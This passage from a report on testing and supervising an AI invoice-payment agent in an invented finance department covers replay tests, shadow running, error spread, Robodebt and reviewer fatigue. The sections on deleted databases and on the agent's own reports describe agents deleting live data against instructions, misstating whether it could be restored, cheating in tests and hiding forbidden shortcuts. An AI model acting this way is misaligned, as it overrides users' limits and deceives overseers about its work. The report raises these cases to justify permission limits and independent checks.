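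The recorded outcome is only what a clerk did, which may have been wrong. The clerks in the invented example usually post freight charges to the wrong account, so an agent that posted them correctly would appear to fail. Two people should judge every case where the agent and the clerk differ, without knowing which decision was the agent's.

The threshold of three wrong payments comes from the earlier calculation, in which the agent stopped saving time at an error rate of about 2.4%. With no wrong payments in 300 invoices, the department can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. With two, the upper limit is 2.1%, and with three it is 2.6%, so the department can no longer rule out that the agent loses time. The threshold is slightly strict because a reviewer would catch some errors before payment.

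Testers should also count the invoices that the agent hands back. The earlier calculation assumed it would hand back a tenth of them. At an error rate of 1%, the saving would disappear if the agent handed back slightly more than half.

A replay can't show what would have happened after a decision that the clerk didn't make. If the agent tries to ask the buyer about a price but the clerk paid without asking, the record contains no reply.

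### Rare cases and injected faults

A random sample of 300 invoices would contain only one or two changes of bank details, so testers have to add rare cases. They can use the 23 rare variants and the harmful invoices that the clerks invented while reviewing the draft.

Some of these cases should stay hidden from whoever writes the procedure. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) does this in a task where an AI model builds an agent to screen supplier invoices. The model's examples omit several types of fault, so it has to ask the customer for the rules that cover them. The finished agent screens 60 invoices, and the scoring gives extra weight to catching the bad ones. The invented department could use the same design to test whether its interviews with clerks uncover exceptions that the recordings lack.

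Each dangerous case also needs a similar but harmless one, as in several of the tasks that Sadon and colleagues designed. If the dangerous case is an invoice with a new account number, the harmless one could have the old number with different spacing. An agent that stops for both has not recognised the danger and will create a lot of unnecessary work for the clerks.

Testers can create other rare cases by interfering with a run, for example by correcting some information after the agent has started. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 24 office, personal and technical tasks, once with the final information from the start and once with a correction along the way. Of the 129 runs that succeeded with the final information from the start, 52 failed when it came as a correction. In 20 other cases, the model succeeded only with the correction. In two of the three finance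 tasks, the correction turned some successes into failures but no failures into successes. All the models had openly available weights and many were small, so leading models would probably do better. Each model ran each version only once, so some of the changes are due to chance.

Testers can also make a tool return garbled data. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026), agents told the customer about a technical problem when they received an error message, but sometimes turned a garbled reply into plausible content. Testers could send the invoice agent a delivery note with scrambled quantities and check whether it invents readable ones.

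One success per case is not enough because agents behave differently from run to run. Banerjee and colleagues ran their 555 customer-service and business tasks three times. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed an average of 85.5% of the tasks per round, but only 78.2% of them in all three rounds. It passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but the results for 30 tasks differed between those rounds.

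Even three successes are weak evidence. An agent that mishandles a change of bank details one time in ten will still pass three runs 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and a rate near 10% is still far too high when a failure could mean paying a fraudster. Testing the worst cases can show that an agent is unsafe, but passing those tests hardly proves that it is safe, so the limits on its permissions are still necessary.

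### A copy of the system

In the first two tests, the agent mostly makes decisions. It then carries them out in a copy of the finance system, and testers compare the database before and after each run, as in LegacyWorld. They should reset the copy each time and give the agent the same permissions it will have at work. Bank transfers and emails must go to a dummy system that only records them, or the agent will pay real suppliers during the test.

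The copy has to include the system's automatic rules as well as its tables and screens. *World of Workflows* (2026) tested agents in a business system with more than 4,000 such rules and 55 active workflows. Leading models consistently failed to predict the further changes their actions triggered. In the invented department, releasing a payment might automatically close the purchase order even though a second delivery is still due. If the copy lacked that rule, the test would not reveal the problem.

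A copy is also the right place to test interruptions. Suppose the agent releases a payment and the system replies only that the request timed out. Trying again could pay the supplier twice if the payment went through, and doing nothing would leave the supplier unpaid if it didn't, so the agent should check whether a payment exists. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks with this kind of ambiguous reply. Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the action had taken effect, but only 14 of 180 when it had not. The ambiguous reply appeared in 310 runs. In 235 of them, the agent did not successfully check the outcome or repeat the action, and in 214 of those 235 it still submitted the task as finished.

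Testers therefore need to try both versions. If they try only the one in which the payment went through, an agent that never checks will look reliable. Under the contract above, the agent may look for the payment but must then pass the invoice to a clerk.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent reads the records for live invoices and proposes an action for each, but software blocks it from changing anything and clerks handle the invoices as usual. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, recommends shadow running because it reveals missing data, unnecessary requests for help and corrections that employees make without mentioning them.

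The clerk should record her own decision before she sees the agent's proposal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this order for reviewing an agent's work in general. If she sees the proposal first, she may accept it without looking closely, and the agreement rate will then partly measure her trust in the agent. Timing her reviews would also show whether each one takes the one minute assumed in the expected saving.

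By the earlier estimate, a month's invoices would include about 14 that follow variants missing from the log. These are the best reason for shadow running, because no tester could have written them in advance. But a one-month test has only a 63% chance of including any particular variant that occurs once a month on average, and it misses most seasonal work. Because the clerks still do all their work during the test, managers will be tempted to end it early, so they should fix its length before it starts.

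Testers should judge each proposal against the contract, even if nothing bad happened. Cong and colleagues audited a marketing agent at an e-commerce company over four weeks. It completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of outcomes visibly broke a policy. But 61% of the workflows that the audit classed as risky contained a violation that nothing had prevented. In a typical case, the agent was about to send an outside platform a campaign draft to which an earlier step had added internal prices. The researchers confirmed such cases by replaying the final action in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm.

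Blocking the agent's changes limits what shadow running can show. After a blocked payment, the agent's next steps no longer resemble those of a real run, and the clerk's own action soon replaces any result the agent would have produced. The test also does not show how carefully clerks will check proposals after several months without an error.

The invoices and proposals from this month remain useful as test material. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests turning such records into regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check nothing has broken. In the invented department, a new model or an edited skill would have to pass these tests before going live.

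Before the test begins, the department should name one person with the authority to stop the project and confirm that this authority is real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests checking this by sending a real rejection through the process. If the finance manager rejects a proposal and the agent's next version still goes live on Monday, the thresholds in the table have no effect.

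## How errors spread once the agent acts

Once the agent in the invented department can make payments, a mistake can spread in four ways.

| Where the error spreads | Example in the invented department | What determines the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Through one run | The agent misreads a quantity and uses it in every later step | How many steps follow, and whether the agent notices |
| Across cases | A wrong rule applies to every invoice in dollars | How many invoices arrive before someone finds the rule |
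| Into other systems | The purchasing software copies a wrong price into the next order | How many systems and agents read the record |
| Into the next procedure | An analyst takes the agent's habits for the clerks' practice | How much of the log the agent produced |

These need different controls. For example, a cap on payment size limits the loss from a bad run but doesn't keep the agent's habits out of the next procedure.

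### Errors that compound within a run

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A run of 20 steps, each 99% reliable, therefore succeeds 82% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require each step to succeed 99.74% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. For a task success rate *s* and a per-step success rate *p*, the number of steps is ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*). At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally reliable, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

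An agent succeeds more often if it catches and fixes its mistakes before they have any effect. If it catches and fixes half of them, 90% of 20-step runs succeed, and if it fixes nine in ten, 98% do. Timing matters because the agent can correct a mistyped amount before it releases a payment, but not after.

The success rate also depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose each step of a 20-step task fails 1% of the time on average. If all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because one invoice in 100 is an unreadable scan, 99% of runs succeed. If no run contains more than one error, 80% succeed. Independent errors give a rate close to that minimum, about 82%, but the failed runs contain only about 1.1 errors each, compared with 20 when the failures cluster.

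Sinha and colleagues tested whether one error leads to more. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as the words came in one at a time. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then put false answers into the models' histories. The more false answers a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Accuracy did not fall in this way for Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

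This effect is probably weaker in the leading models of late 2026, because they also reason before they act. Removing earlier turns from the history helped the other models, and the invented department could do this by starting a new session for each invoice.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, treats independent compounding, in which each step has its own separate chance of error, as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It reports that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. The survey also describes how an agent can lose a safety rule during a long run. Software that condenses the agent's history keeps what the current task needs and may drop a rule that has not come up. A rule such as "Never edit a supplier's record" could be lost this way, so the department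 should enforce it through the agent's permissions as well as its instructions.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

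A similar incident happened in April 2026 at a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, found an access key in the company's code during a routine task. The agent used the key to reach the live database, then deleted it and the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds, but wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, which is a reason for some caution about the technical details in these accounts.

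Both agents could reach data that their tasks did not require them to change, though neither was following an inferred procedure. A deletion that takes nine seconds is too fast for anyone to review and stop. The invented department should therefore keep its backups where the agent's login cannot reach them, and ask a database administrator, not the agent, whether a loss is permanent.

### One wrong rule in many cases

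A wrong rule can do a lot of damage even if every run goes smoothly. Suppose the agent handles all 50 invoices that arrive each working day, and one of its rules is wrong for 2% of them, so it makes one wrong payment a day. If someone finds the error after 15 working days, there are 15 wrong payments. If the software posted each payment in three places, staff have 45 records to repair. At the three hours per wrong payment assumed earlier, the repairs take 45 hours, which cancels about six weeks of the agent's net savings. Finding the error after three days would leave three wrong payments and nine records to repair.

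Five clerks who each made random mistakes on 2% of their invoices would also make about 15 wrong payments in that time, but their mistakes would partly cancel out. If each payment were €100 too high or too low, the net error would typically be a few hundred euros. An agent that overpaid by €100 on all 15 would lose €1,500. A single clerk who misunderstood the rule would also err in one direction, but she would handle only a fifth of the invoices, and a colleague might notice that she handled them differently.

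Identical errors are easier to repair, however. If someone checks a random 5% of the invoices, there is a 54% chance of finding at least one of the 15 wrong payments, whether clerks or the agent made them. If the agent made them, staff can then search for every other invoice that meets the same condition, whereas finding a clerk's slip leads to only one correction.

Companies already make many payment errors without agents. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Trustmi, which checked $240 billion of business payments in one year, says it stopped errors in $1 of every $48. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half the value of those errors, and data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches a fifth each. Trustmi has an interest in showing that errors are common, and a few very large payments could account for much of the total. Still, a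 procedure derived from such records can copy the errors in them.

### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government took an existing procedure, removed most of the checks that people had made, and ran the rest on a far larger scale. This makes the scheme relevant to AI agents, although it used fixed calculations and was not derived from recordings.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that recipients declared with annual figures from the tax office. A Royal Commission later investigated the Robodebt scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview of the old and new procedures.

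| | Before the scheme | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing the most suspicious | From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week |
| A discrepancy in income | A reason to investigate | Enough for a debt unless the recipient explained it |
| Evidence | Officers checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, questioned the employer | Recipients had to find it themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier |
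| Averaging annual income over fortnights | Used in limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient gave no accepted alternative |

Averaging income over the year produces false debts. For example, a hypothetical person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore attributes A$13,000 of undeclared income to the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, even though she declared everything correctly.

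The department wanted to review more cases. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official wrote in November 2014 that 260,000 people had discrepancies for a single year, while staff could review about 30,000. Departmental policy at the time allowed averaging only as a last resort, when officers could not obtain the real figures. Also in November, an adviser in another department, Social Services, warned that the proposed calculation did not comply with the law. According to a December memo, averaging increased debts by 13%. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging.

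Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people contacted the department after receiving a letter, so it could expect to average the income of many people who had never seen its request. It expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

By then the press was reporting many wrong debts. Tribunal members also began to overturn debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. A finance team could make the same mistake by refunding each supplier who complains without asking which rule caused the error.

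The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that this could not establish a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* gives a higher figure, 526,000, for people who received debt notices, many of whom may not have paid anything.

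The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme's results were often inaccurate and that its demands caused recipients and their families to suffer. It also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

Better testing alone would probably not have prevented this, since officials had ignored or concealed several warnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation.

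Repairing the damage is taking much longer than the scheme lasted. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and payments that need individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

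### Wrong records in other systems and agents

Suppose the hypothetical agent accepts an invoice price 5% above the order price without asking the buyer. The purchasing software stores the higher price as the last price paid and proposes it for the next order. The next invoice then passes every check, because the order price it is compared with already includes the 5% increase.

Agents can also pass errors to one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how agents that reuse each other's messages can settle on a shared false claim. Adding agents as checkers helps only if they have independent evidence. If three agents each miss 10% of wrong account numbers, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if they all compare invoices with the same wrong supplier record, none of them will find the error.

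*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of giving an error to all agents and to only one. The researchers arranged agents in six ways, including chains, votes and debates, and had them answer questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles. They inserted a factual error into either the agents' shared input or one agent's input. With three different models, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the agents shared the error, but only by about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it.

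The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when its agents shared an error. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the oldest model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback loop. These Qwen models were far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the losses may differ in newer models.

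It can be hard to find where an error started. Yu and colleagues switched off one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from changes in all the agents' work. Picking the agent whose work had changed most gave the right answer in 43% of tests. A method that allowed for errors passed on from other agents gave the right answer in 77%. In the invented department, someone might first notice a wrong amount in a cash forecast, even though the agent introduced it when reading the invoice.

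The department can protect one check by giving it a separate source of data. For example, the software that releases payments could compare each account number with a list that only two finance managers can edit. If the software instead reads the supplier record that the agent uses, it will approve the same mistake.

### When the agent's work enters the logs

After a few months, most of the department's event log describes what the agent did. Suppose, as before, that the clerks open the delivery note for 60% of invoices and the agent never opens it. If the agent handles 720 of 1,000 invoices, the clerks open the note for 168 of the other 280. The step now appears in about 17% of all cases, even though the clerks work as they did before. An analyst who bases the next procedure on this log and drops steps that appear in fewer than 20% of cases will leave it out.

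The log will also look more orderly. If the agent treats some unusual invoices as ordinary ones, the log contains fewer variants, and the Good-Turing estimate of missing variants falls. Conformance improves too, because the software compares the agent's work with the same model its procedure was based on. A manager could mistake both changes for better work.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in 2024. When they repeatedly trained models on text that earlier models had produced, information about rare events disappeared first. Event logs differ from training text, but an analyst who repeatedly derives procedures from an agent's work could lose rare steps in much the same way.

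If the agent uses a clerk's login, its actions will appear under the clerk's name. The department should therefore give the agent its own account and record whether a clerk acted alone, the agent acted alone, or a clerk approved the agent's proposal.

Excluding the agent's cases also skews the sample, because 150 of the 280 invoices left to the clerks have price differences. A procedure derived only from those 280 would make asking the buyer look like the normal step. To correct this, clerks could process a random 5% of the 720 ordinary invoices themselves. That would be 36 invoices a month, taking 3.6 hours, and an analyst would count each one 20 times to represent the full set.

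### When the process changes

A procedure describes the work as it was when someone recorded it. Process-mining researchers call later changes in the work "drift". A new tax rate changes the work overnight, a move from paper to electronic invoices may take years, and year-end rules apply again every December.

Suppose the finance director announces in January that every invoice above €1,000 needs a second approval. The clerks read the announcement, but the agent still follows a procedure based on October's recordings. If it handles 200 invoices above that amount each month, it breaks the new rule 200 times a month while following its own procedure correctly. Its work also makes the change harder to see in the log, because most entries still show one approval.

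Some drift changes the number of invoices the agent returns. At the assumed rate of one in ten, it would return about 72 of the 720 ordinary invoices a month, and chance would usually keep the number between 56 and 88. A month with 95 would be a reason to look for a change in suppliers, forms or software. But the January rule would not affect this number, because the agent's procedure has no step for returning the invoices the rule covers.

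The department could list the facts the procedure depends on, such as tax rates, approval limits and the people who approve payments, and name someone to report changes to each. It could also give the procedure an expiry date, after which the software stops the agent until the responsible manager confirms that the list is still correct. A six-month limit might work for most of the year, with an extra check before the year-end closing.

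### Limits, stages and delays

With a limit of €2,000 per payment, the 15 wrong payments could cost at most €30,000. The agent might still split a larger invoice into several payments, so the software should also limit the daily total for each supplier.

Limiting how fast an agent can act reduces the damage from sudden failures. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have kept the loss below 20 files in that time. A speed limit would not help if the agent followed a wrong rule and made one bad payment a day, because it would never be working unusually fast.

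In a staged commit, the agent prepares changes and separate software checks them before they take effect. The department could collect each day's payments and release them together at four o'clock. The software can then find problems that are only visible across several payments, such as two payments for one invoice or three suppliers with the same account number. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, finance and payment systems can bring previously separate controls under a single identity. The checking software therefore needs its own login, and the agent should not have permission to change the checks.

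The agent can also try a new version of a procedure on a small number of cases first. If it uses the new version for five invoices a day instead of 50, then over 15 days the wrong rule causes an average of 1.5 bad payments instead of 15. However, there is a 22% chance that none of those 75 invoices meets the condition, in which case the trial does not test the rule.

A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to cancel it. Many invoices are not due for weeks, so the department could hold payments for two working days with little disruption. But if nobody finds the wrong rule for 15 days, 13 payments have already gone out and the hold stops only the last two. A delay is more useful if the software also prompts someone to check, for instance by emailing a supplier at the address already on file before changing its bank details.

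### Repairing the records

Some actions cannot simply be undone, so staff or software must offset them with another action, which programmers call a compensating transaction. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the approach for databases in 1987. Each step in a long process has a matching corrective step, and if the process fails, the software runs the corrective steps in reverse order.

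| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Marked an invoice as paid | Mark it as unpaid | Reports that someone has already sent out |
| Posted an amount to the ledger | Post the opposite amount | Both entries, and possibly a wrong tax return |
| Sent money to an account | Ask for it back | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Emailed a supplier | Send a correction | Whatever the supplier did after the first email |

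The department should write these actions before the agent starts work and test them in the copy of its system, because they can cause new errors. For example, if a supplier has already returned an overpayment and the software also deducts it from the next invoice, the supplier is underpaid.

To find the affected invoices, staff need to know which version of the procedure the agent used for each. The log should record the version, the AI model, the information the agent read and every change it made. It should also record the facts that determine whether a rule applies, such as the currency, because the agent's explanation of its actions may be wrong. In the example, the agent handled 750 invoices in 15 days. Checking them all at six minutes each would take 75 hours. If staff can search the log by version and condition, they need to check only 15 invoices, which would take an hour and a half.

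Staff should first stop the agent and any software that copies its records, then correct the original record, and only then the copies. If they correct the ledger first and leave the supplier's record wrong, the next overnight update may put the error back.

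## Supervising an agent that follows an inferred procedure

An agent's supervisor has to know what a correct result looks like. If she learns this from the inferred procedure, she can notice when the agent departs from it but not when the procedure itself is wrong. For example, a new clerk in the invented department checks a change of bank details against the four-step draft. She finds every step done and approves the payment, because neither she nor the agent knows about the missing phone call.

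### Five forms of oversight

The table compares the options for the 720 ordinary invoices, assuming a reviewer spends half a minute on each of four actions per invoice, one minute on a payment or a finished case, and six minutes on a thorough check.

| Form of oversight | Hours a month | What it catches | What it misses if the reviewer has only the agent's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 24 | Wrong clicks and values, before they take effect | A missing step, since the agent never asks for approval of a step it doesn't take |
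| Approval of consequential actions | 12 | Wrong payments, before the money leaves | Harm from an action that nobody thought consequential |
| Review of every finished case | 12 | Wrong results and patterns across invoices, after payment | A wrong payment with a complete file |
| Thorough check of 149 random cases | 15 | Mistakes that take time to find | Errors the reviewer can't recognise, and most rare cases |
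| Automatic check against the process model | Almost none, apart from false alarms | Skipped or misordered steps in every case | Everything that is wrong with the model |

Requiring approval for every action sends the reviewer 2,880 requests a month, nearly all for harmless actions. She also sees each action on its own, so she may approve a correct-looking account number without checking where it came from. Requiring approval only for consequential actions reduces the requests to 720 and gives her more time for each.

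Automatic conformance checking depends most on the procedure being correct. The software won't flag an agent that processes a fraudulent invoice by following the four-step draft, but it will flag a clerk who logs a phone call to the supplier, because the call isn't in the draft.

A reviewer therefore needs information that the agent did not supply. In the invented department, she could use the task contract, the finance managers' separate list of supplier accounts and the monthly statements from suppliers. A second person in another role can also help. For example, a pharmacist may know something about a patient that an AI system did not ask about. In Utah, where companies are testing AI systems that renew prescriptions, one company proposed labelling every AI renewal so that pharmacists could refer doubtful ones to a physician.

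### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The easiest way to supervise an agent is to read its summaries and investigate only the failures it reports. In the LegacyWorld tests, this would have missed 38 of the 46 bad runs.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, each with variants that a model attempts five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

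In Gray Swan's scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal, although it had passed more of Banerjee and colleagues' customer-service and business tasks than any other system. A high success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model reaches its results properly. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal bad behaviour, so the rates on invoices could be quite different.

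Asking the agent whether it cheated helps only a little. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that cheating could mislead users in tasks where success is hard to verify. It tested five leading models on computer security tasks, and all of them took forbidden shortcuts. When the institute asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The department should check the bank's record of a payment before trusting the agent's account of it.

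### How many cases to check

Suppose 2% of the agent's cases are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no error is 0.98ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98, or 148.3, so 149 cases give a 95% chance of catching at least one error. (For a single month of 720 invoices with 14 errors, 138 are enough, because the sample is a large part of the total.)

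Reviewers do miss errors, however. If a reviewer recognises a share *d* of them, the formula becomes (1 − 0.02*d*)ⁿ.

| Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Cases needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 80% | 186 |
| 50% | 299 |
| 20% | 748 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

A reviewer who misses half the errors has to check twice as many cases to have the same chance of catching at least one. If she still checks 149, that chance drops from 95% to 78%. The last row applies to unmodelled exceptions. If she doesn't know that a change of bank details requires a phone call, she could check every invoice for a year without noticing that the agent skips the call.

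Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence when the reviewer misses some. If she catches every error and finds none in 149 cases, the department can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. If she misses half of the errors, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 4%. By the earlier estimate, the agent stops saving time at an error rate of 2.4%, so the second result does not show that the agent is worth keeping.

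The department can measure how much she misses by planting faulty invoices in her sample, in a form that cannot trigger a real payment. If she finds 10 of 20, her true detection rate is probably between 27% and 73%. Someone else should choose the faults, and some should come from the exceptions that clerks reported in interviews. Otherwise the test covers only errors already described in the procedure.

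Random sampling works for common errors but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the agent is meant to pass all six changes of bank details to a clerk each month but misses one. A random sample of 149 from the 1,000 invoices has only a 15% chance of including it. The department should check every payment to an account it has not used before for that supplier, and take the random sample from the rest. At 15 minutes each, six such checks take an hour and a half. The department should use the bank's records to identify these payments, because an agent that overlooks a change of account will not label the case as unusual.

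Spreading the sample over the month also helps. Reviewing eight cases a day gives a 55% chance of catching, within the first week, an error that affects 2% of cases, whereas a review at the end of the month comes after most of the damage is done.

### Automation bias and review fatigue

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in automated factories and aircraft that also applies to office agents. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and an operator who no longer does the work loses the skill she needs in an emergency. The emergency is also likely to be harder than the work she used to do. Bainbridge added that when a computer decides faster, or on more information, than a person can, the operator cannot check its decision in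 time.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts its output or when it overlooks something. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, although their instruments showed everything they needed. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

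Supervisors are likely to miss a larger share of an agent's errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for target objects, as airport screeners do. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. That is 35 missed targets per 1,000 images in the first case and three in the second. A more accurate agent should therefore still lead to fewer undetected errors, but they will fall by a smaller proportion than the agent's error rate does. The size of the effect may be different for work such as checking invoices.

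The best evidence from current AI use comes from programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The company reached the target after ten months, but the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing code grew by only 50%.

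| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | About 2 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had limited time for careful reading and dealt with the extra work by approving it. Reviewers can also read carefully and approve without comment, so the numbers don't prove that they became careless.

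The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this share as a coarse measure of quality. The automated reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer caught, or some faults may not have surfaced yet. Software companies can also run tests on every change, whereas an invoice department may hear of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains. The invented department should therefore plan the additional review hours before it doubles the agent's workload.

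People may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with active monitoring, which may be an improvement. However, this only works while someone is watching, and a clerk who reviews a batch of payments after the agent has finished can't interrupt it.

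### Loss of skill

Skills can decline quite quickly. A 2025 study looked at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the procedures they did without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months or so before the AI arrived and in 22.4% during about three months afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

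In the invented department, clerks process 36 ordinary invoices each month for the event log, and these also give them practice, at about seven invoices per clerk. Seven may be too few to maintain a clerk's speed, but they remind her what a normal file contains, which she needs to know to notice an odd one. New clerks should process far more because they haven't yet learned the skill.

### Loosening oversight in stages

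An organisation can begin with close supervision and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah has made this a condition of several medical pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments to patients who pay from $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages:

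1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. Bruce has this stage running up to the 500th patient, while ASCO AI in Oncology has it covering 500 patients.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

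The numbers of patients are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a harmful choice for 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 patients, and a less than 1% chance of seeing none among the first 500. But if the harm affected one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no case among the first 500.

The better argument for these thresholds is that the AI can do little harm. It treats only adults, prescribes only topical medicines, excludes severe acne and chooses from treatments that people approved beforehand. The same thresholds would be hard to defend for heart medication. Even with acne, a physician who reviews the same photographs and patient answers that the AI used may repeat its mistake, for instance by missing that the patient's condition is not acne.

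Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. That rate would probably be too low for another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 decisions in advance and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. Random samples are then reviewed monthly. Requiring a minimum agreement rate as well as a number of cases is sensible, but chance can still strongly affect the result over 250 cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first stage 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail it 11% of the time.

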